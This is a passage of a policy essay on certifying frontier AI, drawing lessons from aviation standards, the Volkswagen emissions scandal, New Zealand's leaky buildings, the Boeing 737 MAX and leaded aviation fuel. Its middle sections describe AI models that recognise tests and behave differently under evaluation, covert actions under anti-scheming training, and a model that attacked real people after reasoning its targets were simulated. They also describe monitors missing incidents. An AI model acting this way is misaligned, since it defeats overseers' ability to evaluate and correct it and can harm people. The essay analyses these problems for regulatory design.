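The assumption of a bounded domain is the hardest of these to apply to a general-purpose model. Unlike a runway camera, a language model accepts almost any text, so a user can ignore the developer's list of intended uses and ask it to write a computer virus. The 3/n bound also requires test data that represent the conditions of use, and the developer can't show that they do without a bounded domain.

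The assumption of a fixed model partly holds. The weights of a released version often stay the same while people use it, but developers soon replace it and customers modify it. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* points out that retraining raises new certification questions even for aircraft. Strictly speaking, three million trials without a failure count only for the version tested. To count them towards the next version, a developer would have to argue that both versions fail in the same ways and at similar rates.

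It is also harder to label an explanation of virus genetics as safe or unsafe than to label whether a picture contains a runway, because the safety of the explanation may depend on who is asking. The first edition of the aviation standard also does not cover frontier models, because developers use reinforcement learning to train them.

Finally, aviation's failure rates describe accidents, and the draft standard leaves information security for separate work. But some of the worst risks from frontier AI involve people trying to make the safeguards fail.

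Some parts of an AI service come much closer to meeting the aviation standard's assumptions. A filter that screens conversations for help with biological weapons has one task, can be trained on labelled examples, and can stay fixed between updates. A regulator could set a maximum miss rate for harmful requests and require a new test after each update, while relying on a safety case for the model behind the filter. The test would need a steady supply of new attacks, since a developer could otherwise train the filter to catch only the old ones.

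## When a passed test does not show that a model is safe

A performance-based rule controls only what its test measures, which can be far from what the public wants. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example. US rules limited their emissions of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs and help form smog, to 0.07 grams per mile, and let the manufacturer decide how to meet the limit. To get a model certified, the manufacturer ran a car on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds, and measured the exhaust.

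Volkswagen wrote engine software that recognised this test. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in September 2015, the software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. On rollers, a car's wheels turn while its steering wheel stays still. The software ran the emission controls at full strength when the readings matched the test and weakened them on the road.

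Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by fitting portable equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014, they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. The EPA later said that Volkswagen's emissions were up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, and admitted what it had done only after the EPA and California refused to certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

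The scandal led to a $14.7 billion judgment against the company, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. They point out that the EPA had dealt with a very similar case in 1998, when it sued the leading makers of heavy-duty diesel engines, whose engines also ran cleaner in the test than on the highway. Those companies paid $83 million, the EPA's largest enforcement settlement at the time.

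Coglianese, in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, concludes that performance-based regulation "only works when regulated firms' performance can be assured." A firm free to choose its own method may find a way to pass that the regulator never considered, so a more flexible rule needs closer monitoring. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, asks regulators to stop treating the approach as a panacea and to examine how they would enforce it and each of its alternatives. He doesn't want them to abandon it.

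### Three faults that look alike

When a model passes a safety test and then causes harm, there may be any of three faults. The test may have been unrepresentative, the developer may have optimised the model for the test, or the model may behave differently when it is being tested. The last two occurred together at Volkswagen, where engineers wrote software that changed the car's behaviour during emissions tests. In AI, these two can occur separately, and they need different remedies.

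A test is unrepresentative if its conditions differ from real use in ways that affect the result. One reason this happens is that language models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt, and Levy and Perl cite a warning that benchmarks can therefore "falsely certify unsafe systems." The test's equipment and instructions can also affect the result. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, questioned Anthropic's result on how well Claude Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task unnoticed. METR expected that extra training would raise the score, but Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had flaws and that the true score was probably lower.

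Tests also stop being informative when every new model scores near the maximum, because the scores can't show which models crossed a threshold. Anthropic's main task-based tests of whether its models can automate AI research have reached that point, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is.

A developer that trains a model on text from the internet may train it on a test's answers by accident. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, a METR collection used to measure what AI agents can do, have public solutions. It is unclear how many of those tasks METR used in its best-known benchmark.

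Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Suppose that an unsafe version of a model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If a developer makes 20 such versions and tests each one independently, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The developer may sincerely believe that it has fixed the problem. A regulator that sees only the successful result cannot tell whether the developer is right, so it also needs to know how many versions failed.

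The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when tested, because the developer may not have intended this and may not know about it. This can happen without anyone writing the equivalent of Volkswagen's software. The model learns from its training data what tests look like, and further training may reward it for behaving well in situations that resemble tests.

### What models do when they suspect a test

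In the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to tell the two kinds apart. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple human baseline scored 0.92.

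Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, presents evidence that it does. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user. In tests unlike the training, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after training, the model's reasoning also more often mentioned being evaluated, and when the researchers varied this awareness, greater awareness led to fewer covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear outside testing.

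Models now routinely recognize tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developer intends, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). OpenAI also reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026)).

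A model can mention that it may be in a test and then act as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure does not show how often the model's behavior changed. Anthropic's own investigation of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring that. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity to review transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

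cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about how the awareness changed those choices. Without the direction and size of the effect, nobody can correct the test results for it.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests, and that it recognises nine tests out of ten. In 10,000 tests, evaluators would see about 10 failures instead of 100, so they would have to multiply the measured failure rate by ten to correct it. Extra trials help a lot with rare failures, but here they would only make the estimate of the wrong rate more precise.

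Believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. AISI later recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems.

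Volkswagen's cars were always cleaner in the laboratory than on the road, so a regulator who learned of the software knew which way the test was wrong. A language model that suspects it is being tested might behave better, or it might treat the suspicion as an excuse to behave badly. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This is sound advice for certifiers too, because a developer should not be able to dismiss a failed test by arguing that its model thought nobody could get hurt.

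Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree over whether newer models did better because their training had improved or because they knew they were being tested (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)). Both explanations predict the same test results, so a regulator would need other evidence to choose between them.

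This research has weaknesses. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies that describe models' misbehaviour in human terms need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them. If a model mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested, that is weak evidence that it plans to deceive. But a certifier does not have to settle what the model intends, just as the EPA's case against Volkswagen did not depend on a person having designed the software to cheat.

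### Why METR thought the risk was low anyway

Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. These reports work much like safety cases, and METR has reviewed several of them.

In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible." But METR found significant problems in the analysis behind three of the report's four key claims. METR was also unsure about the conclusion that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. The assessment relied heavily on artificial scenarios without a detailed study of whether the model recognised them as artificial, and it had missed some minor misbehaviour that was found elsewhere.

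METR also criticised the evidence that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The evidence came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic's staff, which METR doubted would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, but a certifier deciding before release would not have that evidence.

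By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways it could be wrong. Models might have stronger covert abilities or recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, or they might misbehave only in particular circumstances that are hard to find.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough.

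They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A certificate based on this reasoning would not stay valid for long. The argument that a model is safe because it cannot do much damage gets weaker with each more capable model, even if the developer repeats every test and gets the same results. An argument based on working safeguards can still hold as models become more capable. A regulator should therefore ask which argument a developer is relying on, and require it to say what new ability would invalidate that argument.

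The developer may notice such an ability late. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low in this area too. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Which remedy fits which fault

| Remedy | Unrepresentative test | Developer optimises for the test | Model behaves differently when tested |
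|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed tests | Little help | Strong help while the test stays secret | Little help if the model can still recognise a test |
| Monitoring in use | Strong help, but usually after release | Strong help, but usually after release | Helps unless the model also reacts to the monitoring |
| Evidence about internal workings | Little help | Some help, if it shows memorised answers | The most direct help, though the methods are new |
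| Requirements on process | Helps if developers must justify their choice of test | Helps if they must report failed attempts and training data | Helps if they must check for it |

After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test cars on driving schedules it had not published. This makes it much harder to design a car for the test. An AI regulator could do the same by keeping its questions secret and replacing them regularly. But a model may still detect that a secret question is part of a test from details such as unrealistic data or inconsistent responses from software tools.

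Making the environment more realistic also creates dangers. AISI gave the models in its July evaluation internet access because real attackers would have it. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, then tightened internet access and began monitoring evaluations as they ran, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes were sensible, but each restriction that protects outsiders may also make the test less realistic.

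Monitoring a model in use avoids much of this problem because the conditions are real. It is the closest thing AI has to West Virginia's road tests. But it works best for faults that are frequent and cause limited damage. A model that would help with a biological weapon once in ten million conversations could go months without a recorded failure.

Monitors can also miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations for cases in which its models had reached real systems, and found three. It relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many records and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search missed a set of records that contained a fourth case, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million records and had Claude review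 the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

Monitoring often means having one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are "poorly understood." *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that, in AISI's pre-release tests, many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were getting weaker, some faster than AISI had expected. A certificate that relies on monitoring should therefore require the developer to retest its monitors for each new model.

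Evidence from inside a model could help to show whether it behaves well in general or only when it is being tested. Researchers can weaken the internal signals associated with recognising a test, run the test again and compare the results. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. A regulator could require developers to report the difference in results for every model they submit. The difference would need careful interpretation, because weakening the signals may change other things about the model and the tools may miss some of the signals.

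Besides limiting pollution, US emissions law prohibited "defeat devices," which make emission controls less effective in normal driving. An AI law could similarly forbid developers from training a model to act differently when tested. That would cover developers who do this deliberately, but an honest developer could produce such a model without knowing it. Requiring developers to look for the difference and report it would cover both cases.

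### Compliance on paper

Prescriptive rules, which tell developers what to do instead of testing what they achieve, can fail too, so they need to be examined just as closely, as Coglianese advises. Volkswagen's cars already had equipment for removing nitrogen oxides. If the EPA had required that equipment and set no limit on emissions, an inspector could have found every part in place and approved the car, even though the software would still have weakened the controls on the road.

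AI safeguards can fail in the same way. A rule might require a developer to run a classifier, a filter that detects dangerous requests. Anthropic had classifiers, but in August 2026 it disclosed a gap in them that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is. An official who checked only that the classifiers were in place might have judged the company compliant throughout that period. Management-based rules have the same weakness, because a developer can write a thorough plan for evaluating its models and follow it faithfully, but use tests that the models recognise as tests.

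Prescriptive rules have an advantage where the required step is valuable in itself and easy to check. An inspector can confirm that a developer kept its test questions out of the training data, or stored every failed result, without interpreting the model's behaviour. Following these rules makes test results more trustworthy, but the model still has to be tested.

Unlike a list of required equipment, a limit on results lets outsiders prove the regulator wrong. The West Virginia researchers needed a car, a way to measure its exhaust and a published limit to compare with the result, but not Volkswagen's software or permission. The Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards had access to the model and a way to test it, but they had no published limit for judging whether what they had found was a failure.

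## Who writes the standards and who judges compliance

Outside researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests only after its cars were on the road. Before a product goes on sale, the public depends on the people who write the detailed standards and the people who decide whether the product meets them. A prescriptive rule puts much of this work on the agency, which does it once, when it writes the rule. A performance-based rule moves the work to standards committees, applicants and reviewers, who have to repeat it for each new method of compliance. The performance-based rule also gives these groups more say over how safe the product has to be.

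### Delays inside the FAA

In a 2020 audit, GAO examined how the FAA handled this extra work in the first three years of Amendment 64. GAO interviewed staff in four of the FAA's eight aircraft certification offices, which had 22 of the 29 projects then known to be using the new rules. It also interviewed 13 aircraft and equipment companies, four associations, and the FAA branch responsible for small-airplane standards. Interviews are a good way to find out where work is delayed, but they can't show how common each problem was, and the companies had a stake in faster approvals. The audit also came early in the amendment's use. By July 2020, the FAA had approved 11 modifications and no new airplanes under it.

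The longest delay was in accepting standards. After the FAA accepted ASTM's 2017 standards in early 2018, it made no decision on any ASTM standard until September 2020. In that time, ASTM published four updates. An applicant that wanted to use a newer edition had to ask the FAA to review it for that one project, which added to the same branch's workload. One applicant said it waited two years for full approval of its method. Companies and FAA staff told GAO that certification could take longer than it had under the old rules.

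Staffing explains much of this. Local certification offices used to approve most designs themselves and consult the standards branch only on unusual ones. Under Amendment 64, the branch had to review far more, but the FAA never assessed how many people the branch would need. In April 2019, the FAA moved the person who coordinated its reviews of ASTM standards to other work, and someone else later added the job to their existing duties. Concerns about travel budgets also kept some FAA specialists away from ASTM's many subcommittee meetings. One who did attend told GAO that he could agree to revised standards promptly because he already knew what had changed, so missing the meetings probably slowed later reviews.

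Applicants had more work too. One standard often referred to several others, and nobody had published a table showing which parts of the standards satisfied which regulation, so applicants made their own. Staff at one office said an applicant had to produce ten times as much documentation as before. Reviewers did not know how much detail to ask for or, in some cases, who should approve a method. Some had heard they should write fewer issue papers and were unsure how else to record a concern.

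Some reviewers and companies checked proposed methods against the old Part 23 in case they had overlooked something. This was prudent, but it meant an applicant could be working with two sets of rules at once.

FAA managers told GAO that reviews of new methods had always been slow and would speed up with experience. They saw no need to assess staffing, because the newest ASTM standards were now available and fewer applicants would need special reviews. GAO was not persuaded, because both the standards and the technology would keep changing. The FAA's own advice to foreign regulators the following June was closer to GAO's view. In a presentation included in ASTM International's *F44 General Aviation Aircraft Regulatory Briefings* (2021), the FAA warned of a "tendency to get behind on standards review" and of a letdown after the effort of writing the rule. It also said that training worked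 better when staff had a real project to apply it to.

The same briefings include a recommendation that lawyers at regulatory agencies let the agencies' specialists vote for or against standards. A manufacturer would then learn of a specialist's objection before designing an airplane around the standard.

GAO now lists all seven of its recommendations as implemented. One concerned measuring the reform's effects, and the table shows what the FAA did about the other six.

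| Problem in 2020 | What the FAA did | When |
|---|---|---|
| No table linking regulations to ASTM standards | Accepted a new edition of the index standard and published a linking table | March 2022 |
| Unclear how to document a proposed method | Published its implementation guide | June 2022 |
| No regular way to collect staff feedback | Introduced a feedback form, alongside outreach meetings | September 2022 |
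| Unclear who approves a method | Named technical section managers as responsible | April 2023 |
| No list of all Amendment 64 projects | Added a field to its project notification system | By 2024 |
| No assessment of staffing needs | Produced a workforce plan | By September 2024 |
| Unclear when to write an issue paper | Gave staff flow charts and a tool for recording other concerns | By April 2026 |

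Most of these are ordinary office tools, and the FAA had postponed the start of Amendment 64 partly to prepare guidance of this kind. GAO received the last of them more than eight years after the rule took effect. Small-airplane designs change slowly enough for the FAA to catch up, but if an AI regulator took as long, several generations of models would appear before it finished explaining its procedures.

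### New Zealand's leaky buildings

A careless review can cost the public much more than a slow one costs applicants. New Zealand's performance-based building code took effect in 1993. Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, explains that builders could use an "alternative solution" if tests, expert advice and comparison with approved methods showed that it met the code. The same reform ended local councils' monopoly on checking buildings by letting private certifiers do it, and councils had to accept their certificates. According to May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, the law did not specify any inspections during construction.

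From the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses became popular. Many had no eaves to keep rain off the walls, and no gap behind the outer cladding to let water drain away. Wind drove rain through cracks and joints, and the trapped water rotted the timber frames. In 2009, the accounting firm PwC estimated that about 42,000 homes had failed, with a range of 22,000 to 89,000, and that repairing them would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

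In *Weathertight buildings*, Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) say that earlier reviews treated the disaster as a failure of the performance-based law, and they question that view. May puts most of the blame on the people and institutions that judged compliance. Councils and private certifiers could not assess the new cladding systems, and central government gave them little guidance. Many certifiers were poorly trained. Some councils avoided strict enforcement because they wanted development, and developers could choose where to build and who would certify the result. May calls the outcome a "race to the bottom" in approvals.

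His best evidence is that similar cladding also leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive. Vancouver banned the method until Canada updated its code. May concludes that New Zealand's houses would probably have leaked under the old rules too, but that officials would have noticed and acted before the problem became a crisis. A comparison with two other places can't prove this, and an official inquiry, the Hunn report, found that New Zealand's code contained too little about keeping out moisture. But one cause was a change to a detailed technical standard. In 1995 New Zealand revised its timber standard to allow untreated pine in buildings (Mosley, 2025, *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*).

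The NZ$11.3 billion is also not the cost of switching to performance-based rules. Layton points out that a proper estimate would compare the reform with what would have happened without it, and count any savings from cheaper building. Just converting the figure from 2008 to 1991 prices cuts it to NZ$5.6 billion. Layton thinks it conceivable, though far from certain, that the reform did more good than harm.

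The threat of lawsuits did not make the certifiers careful enough. Many of the firms responsible had closed or could not be found by the time owners sued, so councils, which could raise local taxes, often paid those firms' share. No court held liable the central agency that approved the certifiers. Mosley describes a complex of 61 townhouses in Auckland, built around 2000 and checked by private inspectors acting for the council. Investigators found serious defects throughout it in 2024, after the ten-year limit for suing had passed.

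In 2004, New Zealand replaced its building regulation system with one that *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes as "still performance-based but more conservative". Private firms can still apply to approve buildings, but they must show they have arrangements to protect consumers. When Layton wrote, 69 councils were accredited, but no private firms were.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX under its largely prescriptive rules for airliners, so performance-based rules are not to blame for the airplane's two crashes. Because Boeing had modified an existing design, some of the requirements dated from 1967. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

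Boeing employees judged much of the 737 Max's compliance on the FAA's behalf. By 2016, the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work to the company, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reports that Boeing's unit had 1,500 people and the FAA office overseeing it had 47. Of those 47, 25 were engineers or technical project managers, or one for every 60 people in Boeing's unit.

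The FAA also relied on Boeing to point out which changes mattered. Boeing designed MCAS for extreme manoeuvres, then expanded it to work at lower speeds in normal flight, but did not identify the change as significant. Some FAA test pilots knew of the expansion, but the agency's engineers did not fully understand the system until after the first crash. An international review, JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that some certification documents still did not reflect the changes to MCAS.

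Most aviation authorities delegate some of this work because manufacturers have expertise that regulators lack. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) of the Boeing 737 MAX concluded that with adequate oversight, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety." But it found that too few FAA specialists had worked on the MAX, that some had limited knowledge of key technical aspects, and that there were signs of undue pressure on Boeing's reviewers. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the structure of the reviewers' unit did not make them independent enough. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* called the FAA's review "grossly insufficient."

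The watchdog also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. More detailed rules might have helped, but the worst errors were in judgements that people have to make under any set of rules, such as how quickly a pilot would recognise a fault and respond. JATR warned that as systems become more complex, complying with every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety."

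After evaluators finish testing an AI model, its developer could make a change like the one to MCAS by giving the model new tools or letting it work longer without supervision. A regulator should therefore require developers to report any change that affects an assumption in the safety case, even if the developer considers it minor.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, run a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. National standards bodies send experts to it, many of whom work for companies with a stake in the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that of the 143 members it counted, 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society.

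Companies employ many of the people who know how AI systems work, just as manufacturers employ many of the experts on ASTM's small-airplane committee, so these proportions do not show that the standards are weak. But drafting a standard takes years of meetings. A large company can pay someone to attend them all, while a charity or small company may manage only a few and miss the one where the committee settles a threshold.

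The work is also late. In 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, by April 2025, but the two bodies missed the deadline. In October 2025, they decided to let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and to publish standards without the usual final vote if an earlier vote had been favorable. A month later, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready.

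The delay therefore gave more power to the smaller group left to finish the drafts, and it let a committee's timetable influence when a law would apply. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver, but the Commission needs enough specialists to do so. Most of JTC 21's current work would not settle how to evaluate a frontier model, because the Commission's request concerned high-risk systems.

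### Who can examine a frontier model

The best-placed public examiners are government institutes such as AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States. They test leading models before release and can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators lack. But AISI has no legal power to inspect a model or block its release, and CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary. A developer that disliked an institute's findings could give it less time with the next model or less access to it.

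Private evaluators have the same weakness, but they can still find things a developer has missed or understated. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data from Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI help with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

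Readers of the public version can't check that judgement without the examples. A developer may have a good reason to withhold such details, since they could help someone evade its monitoring, but it could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing.

A regulator could deal with this problem by having a second team, with no ties to the developer or the first evaluator, read the full evidence and publish whether it supports the conclusion. The evaluator should also be free to say how much its confidence depends on material the public cannot see.

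### Licensed private verifiers

Some proposals would make private evaluators part of the regulatory system. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed an early version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Under their plan, governments would set the outcomes they wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would also rely on independent organisations to verify developers' work.

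Private verifiers could pay higher salaries than a government agency and change their methods faster. Competition between them might produce better tests, but it might also produce easier ones, because a developer that can choose its verifier will be tempted to choose a lenient one. In New Zealand, building developers could choose between councils and private certifiers, and the central agency that was supposed to keep the certifiers competent did not.

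An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and normally chose and paid the auditors themselves. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this for a random group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

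An AI law could copy most of this by having the regulator assign the verifier, collect the fee from the developer, and repeat a sample of the tests. If there were only a few qualified verifiers, random assignment would be harder, and the regulator might have to rotate them instead. Judgements about a safety case are also harder to repeat than measurements of smoke, so the regulator could occasionally give the same evidence to two verifiers and investigate if they disagreed.

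### Staff and access

Regulators of frontier AI need expertise to stay independent, even though the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that make them. May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, warns that weak accountability under newer forms of regulation can lead to "subtle forms of regulatory capture." A regulator with little expertise is even easier to capture, because it has to take the company's word. The FAA could rewrite ASTM's battery standard and withhold acceptance of its electric propulsion standards because it had engineers who understood them. On the 737 MAX, too few of its engineers understood MCAS well enough to challenge Boeing.

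A rough calculation shows how many people an AI regulator might need. Suppose that developers release 20 frontier models a year and that six specialists spend eight weeks reviewing each one. The regulator would need

20 × 6 × 8 = 960 person-weeks a year

If each specialist works 44 weeks a year, the work requires about 22 people. But releases often come close together. If five developers submitted models in the same eight weeks, the regulator would need 30 reviewers at once. These figures are invented, and they leave out investigating incidents, checking verifiers and judging new test methods. The FAA's experience suggests giving the judging of new test methods to a separate team, because otherwise staff will keep putting it off to handle urgent applications.

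Thirty good reviewers would cost little by the AI industry's standards, but they would be hard to hire, and the government would have to pay them much more than most civil servants. Some would come from AI companies and want to return. Banning such moves outright would shrink an already small pool of candidates. It would be more practical to bar reviewers from assessing a former employer's models and to make them wait before joining a company whose models they had assessed.

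These reviewers would also need a legal right to information that developers now share only by choice. To test for dangerous capabilities, they would need the model with its safeguards switched off, and enough computing power and time to find out the most it can do. They would also need records of failed tests and unredacted versions of the developer's internal risk reports. They should be able to interview the developer's engineers without managers present, since the pressure on Boeing's reviewers did not appear in the compliance documents. Because much of this material would help competitors or thieves, the regulator would have to protect it about as well as the developer does.

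The law also has to say what happens when the regulator runs late. Under a licensing law, understaffing will delay useful products and create pressure to approve them without proper review. If the regulator can only block models, understaffing will let unreviewed models onto the market. The government could charge a fee for each application that covers the cost of the review, which would let staffing grow with the number of models. Small developers could pay less. The fee should be the same whether the model passes or fails, and the reviewers' pay should not depend on how many models they approve.

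## Why leaded aviation fuel has been so hard to replace

Even when a regulator with capable staff approves a cleaner product, almost nobody may use it. The FAA gave fleetwide approval to an unleaded aviation gasoline called G100UL on September 1, 2022, according to FLYING's *G100UL Avgas Replacement Set to Soon Hit Pumps*. Only four US airports sold it in summer 2026.

Piston-engine aircraft mostly burn 100LL, a 100-octane gasoline that contains lead. The FAA's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) estimates that about 175,000 of these aircraft are active and used 180 million gallons of 100LL in 2023. If all of that fuel contained the maximum lead its specification allows, 0.56 grams per litre, it held about 380 tonnes.

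### What lead does in an engine

In a gasoline engine, a spark lights a mixture of fuel and air, and the flame should spread steadily across the cylinder. If the mixture gets too hot and compressed, part of it can explode before the flame reaches it. Engineers call this detonation, or knock, and at high power it can destroy an engine. Octane rating measures how well a fuel resists knock. Refiners have added tetraethyl lead to aviation gasoline since 1921 because a small amount raises the octane rating a lot.

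Designers took advantage of leaded fuel's high octane by building engines that compress the mixture more, which produces more power for the same weight. Those engines need high-octane fuel. Simpler engines can use lower-octane fuels such as UL94, a 94-octane unleaded fuel from the Indiana company Swift Fuels. UL94 is suitable for over 70% of the US piston fleet, according to Swift's figure in the National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). But its octane rating is too low for high-performance aircraft, which an airport with only one tank also has to serve.

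### How 100LL became fixed

Leaded fuel is hard to replace partly because the operating limitations in a type certificate name the fuels that an aircraft and its engine may use. Before an owner can use a different fuel, the FAA has to approve it for both the engine and the airframe. For most certified aircraft, a mechanic must then change the placard by the fuel filler, add a supplement to the flight manual and make an entry in the logbook. Some aircraft may also need new pistons, different ignition timing or a system that injects fluid to prevent knock.

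ASTM D910, the consensus standard that defines 100LL, describes a leaded fuel, so an unleaded fuel cannot qualify as 100LL, however well an engine runs on it. Makers of synthetic jet fuel avoided this problem by blending their product with petroleum jet fuel. The blend meets the ordinary jet fuel specification, so it counts as the same grade. The industry calls this a "drop-in" fuel because nobody has to change an aircraft's approval to use it.

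Airports are the other obstacle, because the FAA says most may be unable to offer more than one aviation gasoline. About 3,200 airports report selling 100LL, at an average of roughly 56,000 gallons a year each. The Alameda County Superior Court's *Order Denying Motion of CEH to Enforce and Modify Consent Judgment* (2025), a ruling in a California lawsuit over leaded fuel, puts the cost of a second tank at $300,000 to $900,000. If an average airport needed the tank only for a four-year transition, it would add $1.33 to $4 to the cost of each gallon. Federal grants can help some airports, and others could use a fuel truck instead, but a small airport has little reason to spend the money before its customers ask for a new fuel.

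Potential customers have little reason to ask for unleaded aviation fuel. The FAA points out that owners may not want to alter their aircraft for a fuel they can't reliably buy, and airports may not want to stock a fuel that few aircraft can use.

### The search for a drop-in fuel

The FAA has supported research on unleaded aviation gasoline since the early 1990s. The Coordinating Research Council, an industry body, evaluated 279 experimental fuels and ran engines on nearly 80 unleaded blends.

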